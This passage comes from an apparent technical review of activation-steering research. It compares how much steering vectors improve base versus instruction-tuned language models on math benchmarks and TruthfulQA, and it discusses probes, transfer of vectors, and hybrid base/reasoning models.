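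But Qwen2.5-1.5B started even lower, at 0.5%, and gained 22 points. A low starting score can't be the whole explanation, although the reason for the low score could matter. If a model solves problems correctly but gives the answers in the wrong form, training can fix that quickly once a few answers come out right. A model that can't solve the problems earns no reward to learn from.

The earlier paper's results on GSM8K are more informative. Vectors trained on these grade-school problems raised the Llama base model's GSM8K score from 1.1% to 70.4%, slightly above the unsteered instruct model's. The steered base model could evidently follow the prompt, work through several steps and put its answer in the place used for grading. Yet with the same vectors it scored only 22.8% on MATH, compared with 32.5% for the unsteered instruct model. With vectors trained on MATH itself, the base model scored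 22.1% on MATH.

Training all of the base model's weights didn't close the gap with the instruct model either. The fully trained base model reached 27.4% on MATH. On the poster's six benchmarks it scored 11.5%, while the instruct model scored 21.7% without any steering. The simplicity of fixed vectors therefore wasn't the main limit.

The most likely explanation is that Meta's post-training added some mathematical ability that the Llama base model lacked, or had in a form that reinforcement learning couldn't elicit. If so, b in the gain formula would be clearly above zero for harder mathematics and perhaps close to zero for grade-school arithmetic. Giving the base model several hundred attempts at each problem would help settle this, but Sinii and colleagues report only the average accuracy of single attempts.

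### What pretraining contributes

Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on a large amount of mathematical text, so its base models may have more mathematics for steering to bring out. The Qwen2.5-Math models allow a check of this within one family. On the poster, Qwen2.5-7B scores 24.2% without steering and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 24.8%. With steering, they reach 36.4% and 43.3%. The extra mathematics in pretraining barely affected the unsteered score but raised the steered score by about 7 points.

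This suggests that trained vectors can reveal abilities a model learned in pretraining that its default score can miss entirely. It would also explain why the Qwen pairs behave so differently from the Llama pair. If pretraining has already taught a model most of the mathematics, instruction tuning has little to add and mainly makes that knowledge usable. Newer base models trained on instruction data, such as Olmo 3, may behave more like Qwen than like Llama.

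### How much of the headroom was format

The gains above could come from better reasoning or from a much shallower change, such as a more useful opening to the answer. The last-layer vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made answers begin with "To", which shows how much a shallow change can help.

No later layer processes this vector, so it adds a fixed amount to each token's score, apart from the final rescaling. This has a noticeable effect only where the token was already a plausible choice. If a vector adds 2 to the score of "To", it raises a probability of 10% to 45%, but a probability of 0.01% to only 0.07%. "To" is a natural way to begin a solution and rarely fits in the middle of one, which is presumably why Sinii and colleagues found the effect concentrated on the first token across 1,000 prompts. The finding held when they trained the vector on a different set of problems.

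Since "To" raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points under both decoding methods, the full gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B can be split roughly into steps:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 14.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 24.8 |
| Greedy decoding, answer begins with "To" | about 35 |
| Greedy decoding, vectors at every layer | 42.6 |

Changing the decoding method and supplying one word, without any vector, therefore produces about three quarters of the improvement from 14.3% to 42.6%. Only the remaining 7 or 8 points need further explanation.

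Some of that remainder may be shallow too. A vector at the second-to-last layer also promoted "To", newlines, Python comment markers, and words about the problem-solving process. In one example, "calculations" became more likely in place of "solution", and Sinii and colleagues suggest this change may keep the model from finishing too early. The vectors in the middle layers work best but are harder to interpret, and some might improve the reasoning itself.

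In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the last-layer vector makes "Step" more likely, but the effect is much weaker. Under sampling, it raised the score from 11.7% to 14.7%, about a fifth of the gain from vectors at every layer. Under greedy decoding, it had almost no effect, and adding "Step" to the prompt helped more. Sinii and colleagues think this is because a fixed vector keeps acting on every later token, where it can do harm.

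For Qwen2.5-1.5B, answer format probably accounts for most of the early gain. The 2025 paper gave credit only for correct answers in a box, and under that rule the unsteered base model scored 0.6% on GSM8K. Vectors trained on GSM8K raised its score to 73.8%. The same vectors raised its MATH score from 1.5% to 48.7%, close to the 51.4% it reached with vectors trained on MATH itself. GSM8K's grade-school problems can't have taught the model competition mathematics, so it must have known much of it already.

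All of this still counts as headroom, but it is the kind that instruction tuning should use up. A tuned model has been trained on many good answers, so it can start one properly and put the result in the right place, and it rarely needs greedy decoding to stay on track. That would explain why the Qwen2.5-7B instruct model left so little for the vectors to improve, though nobody seems to have tried the "To" prefix on that base and instruct pair.

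### Trained vectors against full fine-tuning

A small gain from steering could also mean that the vectors are too weak, even though the model has room to improve. One check is to train all the weights with the same rewards and see whether the model does better than it does with steering. The averages below are for sampled answers, and a dash means the group's papers and poster give no figure.

| Model | Unsteered | Vectors | All weights |
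|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11.7 | 25.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 35.8 | 38.9 | – |

In the first two models, the vectors recover about 96% of the gain from full training. On the poster, the vectors score slightly higher than full training for Qwen2.5-14B, at 42.3% against 41.3%. Under greedy decoding, they match full training less closely for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at 42.6% against 46.0%.

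The 2025 paper found some larger gaps. On GSM8K, the vectors left the Llama base model 6 points behind full training. LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices, lets the correction vary from one token to the next. It closed most of the gap on GSM8K but less than half of the gap on MATH, where the Llama base model scored 22.1% with vectors, 24.3% with LoRA and 27.4% with full training.

Sinii and colleagues conclude from the close matches that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies reasoning the base model already has. The conclusion rests on their stated working assumption that a vector can strengthen existing features but can't create new ones. That assumption is less secure with a vector at every layer than with a single vector, since Llama's 32 vectors can store 32 times as much as one. The transfer from GSM8K to MATH is better evidence for elicitation than the small number of parameters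 is.

The comparison also can't show how close the models came to their latent ability. Vectors and full training learned from the same kind of reward on the model's own attempts, so both would miss a skill that never appears in those attempts. The comparison does make it unlikely that the vectors were a poor substitute for reinforcement learning in these models. There is no such comparison for the Qwen instruct models, which matter most to the argument.

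No later study appears to have repeated the base-and-instruct comparison with trained vectors. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, which used Qwen3 models and two distilled reasoning models from DeepSeek. They first trained a teacher copy of each model with reinforcement learning, then froze the original and trained one vector per layer to make its predictions match the teacher's. The vectors recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain on most tasks, which included science and code as well as mathematics.

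The vectors also matched full training in models that had already been heavily distilled. But when the teacher had not learned through reinforcement learning and its outputs differed more from the student's, the vectors did much worse and training sometimes collapsed. Full training handled the larger differences best, followed by LoRA. Cai and colleagues attribute the gap to corrections that need to vary with the input, which a fixed vector can't provide. In the layers near the output, where fixed vectors were weakest, letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved the results.

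A fixed vector may thus reproduce the effects of reinforcement learning well but those of learning from someone else's solutions poorly. If Llama's instruction tuning was more like learning from someone else's solutions, steering the base model would fall short of the instruct model even with an ideally trained vector.

### Moving vectors from base to instruct models

If instruction tuning leaves a model's useful directions in place, a vector trained on the base model should also work in the instruct version. Sinii and colleagues tested this by swapping the vectors within each pair:

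| Instruct model | Unsteered | With base model's vectors | With own vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same template | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat template | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 |

In the first three rows, the borrowed vectors give 94%, 55% and 74% of the gain that each instruct model gets from its own vectors. The 55% is a share of only 3 points, so it is much less certain than the others. These results support the assumption that steering still works roughly the same way after tuning, at least for these models. In the 1.5B Qwen pair, the vectors had nearly the same final effect although only one model was instruction-tuned.

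Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Vectors trained on the instruct models gave the base models only 28% to 38% of the gain they got from their own vectors. A plausible reason is that a base model's vectors have to supply both a suitable answer format and whatever improves the mathematics. An instruct model already has the format, so its vectors don't have to supply it, and a base model steered with them still lacks it.

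In the last row of the table, the effect of the Llama base model's vectors on the instruct model depended on the prompt template. They raised the instruct model's score by nearly 14 points with the plain-text template they were trained with, but had no effect with the chat template. In the other direction, vectors trained on the instruct model with the chat template left the base model at 0.95%, almost the same as its unsteered score.

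The base vectors did more than repair the plain-text prompt. With them, the instruct model reached 17.0% on that prompt, well above the 11.8% it got with the chat template alone. But this extra benefit didn't carry over to a different prompt. A vector may therefore fail in a tuned model because of the template it was trained with, even when the model still has room to improve.

Transfer can also fail between two tuned models with the same architecture. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction controlling cognitive biases such as base-rate neglect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not transfer cleanly to a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their direction came from a classifier, and they measured biased judgement rather than mathematical ability, so the result doesn't contradict the transfer that Sinii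 and colleagues found. But it suggests that directions that still work after instruction tuning won't necessarily work after distillation.

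## Truthfulness benchmarks: tuned models gained as much or more

Developers include a lot of mathematics in post-training, so we would expect steering to add little on math problems. In early instruction tuning, they focused much less on keeping models from repeating popular myths. Most of the evidence on this comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA. In the first steering experiments on it, tuned models gained at least as much as their base models.

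### What TruthfulQA measures

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The researchers tested draft questions on that model and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them first. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, presumably because they had learned the popular falsehoods better.

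This makes the benchmark attractive for steering, since a model that repeats a myth because it is common in its training text may well have learned the truth too.

An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as true. To stop models from scoring well by refusing everything, graders also judge whether each answer is informative. The usual score multiplies the two:

score = (% true × % informative) / 100

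A model whose answers are 80% true and 90% informative scores 72. Of the answers a person with internet access gave, 94% were true and 87% were both true and informative.

The product of the true and informative rates can differ a lot from the share of answers that are both. Lin and colleagues' most truthful GPT-3 setup gave true answers to 58% of questions and informative answers to 63%. The product is about 37%, but only 21% of its answers were both. Refusals can also raise the product. Suppose a model always gives an informative answer and is right 30% of the time. It scores 30. If it declines to comment on half of the questions it would have got wrong, 65% of its answers count as true and 65% as informative, so its score rises to 42 even though it gives no more correct answers.

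### Inference-time intervention, step by step

Li and colleagues developed their method, inference-time intervention, on LLaMA-7B. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which each compute a short vector before the layer adds the results to the residual stream. The method steers some of these heads instead of the whole stream:

1. Pair every question with its true and false reference answers. This gives 5,918 labelled pairs.
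2. Run the model on each pair and record every head's output at the last token.
3. For each head, train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell true answers from false ones, and test it on pairs left out of its training. Many heads do no better than chance. The best one, in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time.
4. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues settled on 48.
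5. For each of these heads, find the direction d from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. This is a contrastive vector, scaled to length 1. Also measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along d.
6. While the model writes its answer, shift the output of each chosen head at every token:

x′ = x + ασd

Multiplying by σ puts the heads on a common scale. If a head's activations typically vary by 0.1 along its direction, a strength of α = 20 moves its output by 2. That is a large shift for one head, but the method steers only a minority of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads. Steering all heads gave a best score of 35.4, compared with 42.3 for selected heads. Random directions reached only 31.2, less than a point above the unsteered model, so the choice of direction matters.

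For their main comparison, the researchers found the steering vectors on half of the questions, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves, so no vector was tested on the questions used to find it. But Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for models that have seen none of its questions, and steering with vectors derived from the benchmark's own answers does not fully meet that condition. The steered scores are therefore weaker evidence of truthfulness elsewhere than ordinary TruthfulQA scores would be.

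### The first results

Li and colleagues also steered Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that other groups had instruction-tuned from LLaMA-7B. In *Truth Forest*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) extended the method by training several probes per head, each at right angles to the others, and combining their directions. They also recorded activations at random points within an answer instead of only at its end, which produced most of the improvement. They tested Llama 2 and its chat version as well.

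| Method and model | Unsteered | Steered | Gain | Share of the distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inference-time intervention** | | | | |
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 30.5 | 42.3 | 11.8 | 17% |
| Alpaca (tuned) | 32.5 | 65.1 | 32.6 | 48% |
| Vicuna (tuned) | 51.5 | 74.0 | 22.5 | 46% |
| **Truth Forest** | | | | |
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 29.6 | 50.2 | 20.6 | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B (base) | 37.5 | 56.0 | 18.5 | 30% |
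| Alpaca (tuned) | 40.7 | 70.5 | 29.8 | 50% |
| Vicuna (tuned) | 55.4 | 78.8 | 23.4 | 52% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B (tuned) | 58.6 | 76.7 | 18.1 | 44% |

Both measures go against the simple argument. Alpaca and Vicuna gained more points than LLaMA with either method. Llama 2-Chat gained about as many as Llama 2 despite starting 21 points higher, so it closed a larger share of the remaining distance. This calculation uses 100 as the ceiling, which is generous given the human participant's score. A lower ceiling would favour the tuned models more, because they start closer to it.

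Alpaca is the oddest case. In Li and colleagues' test it started just 2 points above LLaMA, so instruction tuning had barely changed its performance on this task, and the argument gives no reason to expect a smaller gain from steering. But it also doesn't explain why Alpaca's gain was almost three times as large as LLaMA's. In the formula gain = e(L − D), D barely moved, so L or e must have risen. General instruction data is unlikely to have raised L by teaching Alpaca much about popular myths. It's more plausible that e rose because the same method worked more efficiently on a model that was used to answering questions.

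Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat are harder to reconcile with the argument. Tuning raised their unsteered scores by about 20 points each, yet the gain from steering didn't shrink. This may be partly because truthfulness was not the main aim of tuning at the time. Li and colleagues note that early reinforcement learning from human feedback barely improved TruthfulQA scores in two other groups' work.

### Stronger pushes and better vectors

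The tuned models may have gained more because steering changed their predictions more. Both groups measured this change on ordinary web text, using the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after steering. The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same. If two tokens are equally likely and steering raises one of them to 90%, it is about 0.37.

With inference-time intervention, the KL divergence was 0.27 for LLaMA, 0.61 for Alpaca and 1.41 for Vicuna. With Truth Forest, it was below 0.1 for both base models and between 0.22 and 0.54 for the tuned ones. The tuned models' predictions therefore moved further, and the base models might have gained as much if theirs had moved as far. However, KL divergence measures the effect of the steering vector rather than its size, so tuned models might just respond more to the same vector.

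Another result from Chen and colleagues is better evidence that the table understates how much steering can improve the base models. They tested a variant of Truth Forest that keeps the random sampling points but uses plain differences of averages as its directions. It raised base LLaMA's score from 29.6 to 63.2, a gain of 33.6 points, which is more than any model gained in the table. If the vectors only elicited what the model already had, there were at least 33.6 points to elicit, and the original intervention elicited little more than a third of them. Chen and colleagues give no results for this variant on the tuned models, which might again have gained more than the base models.

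The order of the models can even reverse. In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used several vectors for different kinds of error and steered more strongly when a probe rated the current activation as less truthful. LLaMA gained 19.2 points, Alpaca 9.4 and Vicuna 5.8, as the argument predicts, but Llama 2 gained 7.0 and Llama 2-Chat gained 16.9. These are the same five models on the same benchmark, so which version gains more evidently depends on the steering method as well as on tuning.

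Small differences are weak evidence here, because the same unsteered model, Alpaca, scored 32.5 in Li and colleagues' tests, 40.7 in the Truth Forest tests and 35.1 in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### Examples in the prompt

Base LLaMA could improve without a steering vector. When Li and colleagues let each method use only 5% of the benchmark's questions, putting worked examples in the prompt raised the score from 30.5 to 49.5, compared with 43.5 for steering alone.

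All three groups also steered LLaMA-7B on top of such a prompt. This tests the logic of the argument within one model, with a prompt in place of tuning:

| Steering method | Tested by | Gain with the plain prompt | Gain with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention | Li and colleagues | 13.0 | 1.9 |
| Inference-time intervention | Chen and colleagues (*Truth Forest*) | 7.8 | 2.3 |
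| Inference-time intervention | Wang and colleagues | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Adaptive activation steering | Wang and colleagues | 16.1 | 7.1 |
| Truth Forest | Chen and colleagues (*Truth Forest*) | 9.1 | 11.6 |

The examples raised the unsteered score by 13 to 19 points, and the original intervention then added almost nothing in any of the three tests. That fits well with the argument that steering adds little once a good prompt has elicited the ability. But Truth Forest raised the score slightly more with the examples than without them, so the model could still improve after prompting, and the original intervention was too weak to produce that improvement.

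### Knowledge or caution

Li and colleagues found that stronger steering made LLaMA answer "I have no comment" more often. The invented example above shows that refusals could in principle produce a gain as large as LLaMA's.

Refusals probably don't account for much of the gain in truthfulness. Each score is the truth rate multiplied by the share of informative answers, so dividing it by the truth rate gives that share. For LLaMA, the intervention raised the truth rate by 13.5 points, from 31.6% to 45.1%, while informativeness fell only from about 97% to 94%. Vicuna's truth rate rose by 33 points and its informativeness fell by 9. The worst case is Llama 2, a base model, whose truth rate rose by 34 points under Truth Forest while its informativeness fell from 92% to 75%, so up to about half of its additional true answers may be refusals.

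These figures also imply that the share of answers that were actually both true and informative rose by at least 7 points for LLaMA, 17 for Vicuna and 32 for Alpaca, even if the true and informative answers overlapped as little as possible after steering and as much as possible before it. So the tuned models' lead isn't just an effect of multiplying the two rates.

But a model can be cautious without refusing. Many TruthfulQA questions invite a false claim, so denying the claim is often right, and a vector that promotes denial would raise the score. This is less of a problem in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, where the model has to give a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. On that version, the intervention raised LLaMA's score from 25.7% to 28.8%, Alpaca's from 27.8% to 31.9% and Vicuna's from 33.3% to 38.9%. The tuned models still gained slightly more, but most of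 the improvement seen in free answers disappeared. The vectors seem to have changed how the models wrote their answers more than which answers they rated as likely.

Some of the benefit carries over to ordinary knowledge questions. Li and colleagues tested the vectors they had found on TruthfulQA, unchanged, on multiple-choice questions about other material. Base LLaMA's score rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries) and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. Declining to answer can't raise the score on any of these tests. Li and colleagues suspect that MMLU gained more than TriviaQA because its questions and answers look more like TruthfulQA's, so part of that gain may come from handling the format better. They ran these tests only on the base model, so their results don't show whether the larger gains of Alpaca and Vicuna involved any extra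 knowledge.

### What the probe reads

The case for hidden knowledge in LLaMA began with a 40-point gap between the accuracy of a probe on its activations and the accuracy of the model's own answers. Guessing raises the probe's score, and the probe only has to classify answers that someone else wrote, while the model has to write its own. The probe may also be detecting something other than truthfulness.

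Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used a simple classifier to pick out TruthfulQA's true answers from six features of style, including counts of negations, hedges and words. The classifier used neither a language model nor the questions, and it was right 68.9% of the time. Style alone was therefore enough to get more than halfway from chance (50%) to the accuracy of LLaMA's best head (83.3%), although the two tests used different sets of answers.

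Namjoo and colleagues used a version of TruthfulQA with two answers per question. Its creators released this version in 2025, after other researchers had scored well on the multiple-choice version with exam tricks such as picking the odd one out.

The researchers then wrote 131 new questions about the same misconceptions, but gave the false answers the style of TruthfulQA's true ones. A classifier trained on TruthfulQA with the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, was right 26.7% of the time on these reversed questions, far worse than guessing. On neutral questions with naturally written answers, it was right 63.4% of the time. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the TruthfulQA pairs whose style most revealed the answer and retrained the classifier, it reached 45.0% on the reversed questions. Some other models' classifiers did much better.

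A "truthful direction" from TruthfulQA is therefore partly a direction toward denial and hedging. Tuned models have had more training in writing complete, careful answers, so they may be easier to steer toward that style. This could explain why the intervention improved Alpaca so much more than LLaMA, though none of these experiments tests that explanation.

Language models seem to represent truth as well as style. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed contrastive vectors from plain statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, for three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They used the vectors to switch each model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Averaged over six sets of statements, steering achieved 74% of the largest possible shift in the base model, 80% after instruction tuning alone and 76% in Meta's finished instruct model. The base model's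 vector worked as well in the instruct model as the instruct model's own vector.

This supports the premise that steering is about as efficient after tuning as before, at least for short verdicts on simple facts. It also makes a clearer representation of truth a less likely explanation for Alpaca's large gain. But Du and colleagues steered the model toward the wrong verdict each time ("TRUE" on false statements and "FALSE" on true ones), so their experiment measures control over the output rather than extra ability.

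TruthfulQA has two further flaws that matter more for recent models. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchMarker* that 47% of its items are on the web, where developers may have collected them as training data. Across the benchmarks they studied, models tended to do better on such items. Some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are also debatable. Lin and colleagues recruited outside checkers, who disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, partly because the checkers made mistakes. Small differences between scores above about 90 are therefore hard to interpret.

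### Current tuned models

Newer instruct models start much higher, at roughly 50 to 80, so they should show whether tuning has used up the room for improvement. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, concludes that it largely has, at least for methods that adjust the output token by token. Sun rebuilt inference-time intervention for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and at the method's best setting, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 59% to 56%.

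That is a weak test of steering. It covered only 100 questions, and Sun estimates that even 200 are too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 5 points. Sun tried strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, while Li and colleagues had needed 15 to 20. The grading was also unstable, with the same unsteered answers scoring 59%, 83% or 70% depending on which model judged them and how Sun worded the judge's instructions.

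Sun's other results show that the model could still do better after tuning, even if this particular vector couldn't elicit the improvement. Asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reason before answering raised its score from 61% to 73% on 200 questions. Asking for brief thinking and a short answer raised it to 75%, so length doesn't explain the gain.

Stronger steering methods do produce large gains in the same generation of models. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's TruthfulQA score from 62.0 to 85.1 on the original two-fold test, and 95% of the steered answers were informative. That gain closes 61% of the distance to 100, a larger share than for any of the 2023 models. However, their method trains a small network to choose the heads and adjust the vector for every question, which is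 closer to fine-tuning than to adding a fixed vector. The network is trained on TruthfulQA's own true and false answers, so it could easily have learned the benchmark's style.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, used a single fixed vector at one layer. They started from differences between average activations and filtered out directions along which other kinds of text also vary, to remove incidental topic and style. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 51.8 to 80.3. The score of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct rose from 79.5 to 92.2, compared with 84.8 using an ordinary difference of averages. A short written instruction raised Llama's score to 58.7 and lowered Gemma's.

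These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Xenos and colleagues picked the steering strength with the highest score. Their filter compares truthful answers with untruthful ones, so it may not remove a style that nearly always accompanies truthful answers in TruthfulQA. Still, a gain of 28.5 points in a 2024 instruct model would be unlikely if tuning had left nothing for steering to elicit.

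None of these recent studies steers the matching base model, so they can't show whether tuning shrank the gain from steering. The nearest figure is from Wang and colleagues, who raised the Llama 3 base model from 31.2 to 41.7. Liao and colleagues gained 23 points on the instruct version, but the difference between the two gains would mostly reflect their different steering methods.

A better benchmark would separate a model's knowledge from its honesty, as MASK is designed to do. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) spreads a steering vector across a model's layers, with different strengths at different depths. Six of the seven models tested were more honest on MASK with this method than with no steering or with steering at a single layer. The models studied included Llama and Qwen instruct models. Steering can evidently still elicit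 things that tuned models leave out of their answers. But a gain in honesty doesn't add to a model's knowledge, and it gives little evidence about whether steering would help the model solve harder problems.

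## Rebuilding post-training's gains by steering the base model

Another way to test the argument is to steer only the base model and see how much of tuning's improvement the vectors reproduce. If they bring the base model up to the tuned model's score, the ability was already there and training mostly elicited it. The tuned model has then used up at least that much of the original headroom. Researchers measure this with the gap recovered:

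gap recovered = (steered base − base) / (tuned − base)

If a base model scores 40, its tuned version scores 80 and the steered base model scores 70, steering has recovered 75% of the gap. In the gain formula's notation, this ratio is e(L − D)/a.

A high value suggests that tuning mostly elicited ability the base model already had, but it doesn't measure how much is left to elicit. In the example, the base model's latent ability is at least 70, but it could be 80 or 95. If it is 95 and tuning left it unchanged, steering could still elicit another 15 points from the tuned model.

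### How the hybrid model works

Venhoff and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of this kind. They suspected that base models can already make the individual moves of good reasoning, such as checking a result or splitting a problem into parts, and that training teaches a model when to make them. So they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model decides when to steer it, and towards which move:

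1. **Sort the reasoning model's sentences.** The reasoning model answers about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The researchers average its activations over each sentence and train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each average as a mix of a few recurring directions. They allow only 5 to 15 directions, so each one comes to represent a broad kind of reasoning step. A language model names them from example sentences, giving labels such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Generating Candidate Answers".
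2. **Find the disagreements.** The base model reads the reasoning model's solutions to about 9,800 training questions. The researchers mark every token that differs from the base model's first choice, and the autoencoder assigns each marked position to a category.
3. **Train one vector per category.** The base model's weights stay frozen. Training adjusts the vectors, which act a little over a third of the way through the layers, to make the reasoning model's token more likely at the marked positions. A small network learns to set the strength from the base model's own activation.
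4. **Generate an answer.** Both models read the text so far. If they prefer the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If they differ, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations and picks a category c, and the base model chooses the token with that category's vector added.

The steered activation is therefore

h′ = h + α(h, c)v_c

where the reasoning model supplies only c and the decision to steer at all.

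One MATH-500 problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B got it wrong without steering. The hybrid first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and reached the correct answer, 17. The steering vectors acted on about 12% of its tokens.

### Results for nine pairs

Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids for nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models. Another four were trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, was trained on reasoning demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. The scores below are for MATH-500, and the second-to-last column shows the gap recovered, averaged across MATH-500, GSM8K and 1,000 other MATH problems.

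| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered | Average gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning** | | | | | | |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% | 95% | 6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% | 81% | 5% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% | 62% | 6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 68% | 12% |
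| **Distillation** | | | | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% | −2% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% | −3% | 13% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% | 19% | 13% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| **Both** | | | | | | |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% | 20% | 23% |

The hybrids for the reinforcement-trained models averaged 76% while steering only about 5 to 12% of tokens. The paper's 11% for distilled models matches the average only if QwQ-32B is included; without it, the four purely distilled models average about 8.5%. The hybrids for these four steered more tokens than most of the others, so too little steering doesn't explain their poor results.

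The hybrids recovered 76% of the gap on average, but they did better on easy problems than on hard ones. For the two larger Open-Reasoner-Zero models, they recovered 88% and 94% of the gap on GSM8K but only about half of it on the harder MATH problems. The very high figures for the smallest model are less certain, because reinforcement learning had improved its MATH-500 score by only 9 points. With 500 questions, the hybrid's score alone has a standard error of about 2 points, which is enough to change the share of the gap recovered by more than 20 percentage points.

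The base models and hybrids used greedy decoding, so the gains don't come from correcting a high sampling temperature. But the prompts may have made the hybrids look better. The base models were only asked to answer the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues kept the base prompt minimal so that any reasoning would come from the vectors, but a better prompt might have closed part of the gap without steering.

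### Does distillation raise latent ability?

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. They also conclude that distillation adds new mechanisms, because the stronger model being distilled may reason in ways the base model can't.

New mechanisms could raise latent ability along with the default score. If they do, we would expect steering gains to shrink after reinforcement learning, but not necessarily after distillation.

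The paper's second piece of evidence is that the vectors for distilled models were much worse at predicting the reasoning model's tokens during training. This adds little, since vectors that can't predict those tokens would be unlikely to reproduce the model's score. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery could also come from a weakness in how they optimized the vectors.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, provides more independent support. The team compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B with those of several trained versions. One version trained with reinforcement learning had nearly the same probabilities as the base model at over 98% of positions, and another did at over 83%. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions. Where reinforcement learning changed the probabilities substantially, the trained model's most likely token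 was among the base model's top three at least 80% of the time. When about 38 tokens per answer were replaced with tokens from the version with fewer changes, the base model's AIME 2024 score rose from 8% to 25%, the same as that version's.

But a model can learn to reason differently without becoming able to solve more problems. The three 32B reasoning models in the table all started from Qwen2.5-32B, so they can be compared. On GSM8K, the base model scored 69% and the distilled model 98%. The hybrid built from the distilled model reached only 78%, but the one built from Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 96%, closing about 93% of the gap between the base and distilled models. On MATH-500, it closed 57% of that gap.

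So the base model could reach much of the distilled model's accuracy in another way. At this size, recovery for distillation seems to be low more because the vectors poorly reproduce the distilled model's way of reasoning than because the base model can't solve the problems. The increase in latent ability, b, may be modest on these tests.

For Llama 3.1 8B, distillation probably added a lot. It raised the MATH-500 score from 32% to 94%, and the hybrid recovered almost none of that gain. When Sinii and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to all the weights of the same base model, the model reached only 27% on MATH. The two experiments used different prompts and grading, but that is hardly enough to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

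Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, give another reason not to assume that all distillation adds new mechanisms. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions, once by adjusting all its weights and once with the smallest possible LoRA. For each weight matrix W, this LoRA learns two vectors, a and b (unrelated to the a and b of the gain formula), and changes the output to

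Wx + b(a · x)

The added direction b is fixed, like a steering vector, but its strength depends on the input x. The LoRA had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model has weights, yet it recovered most of the gain that full training got by learning from a stronger model: 73% on AIME 2024, 86% on MATH-500 and 90% on GPQA.

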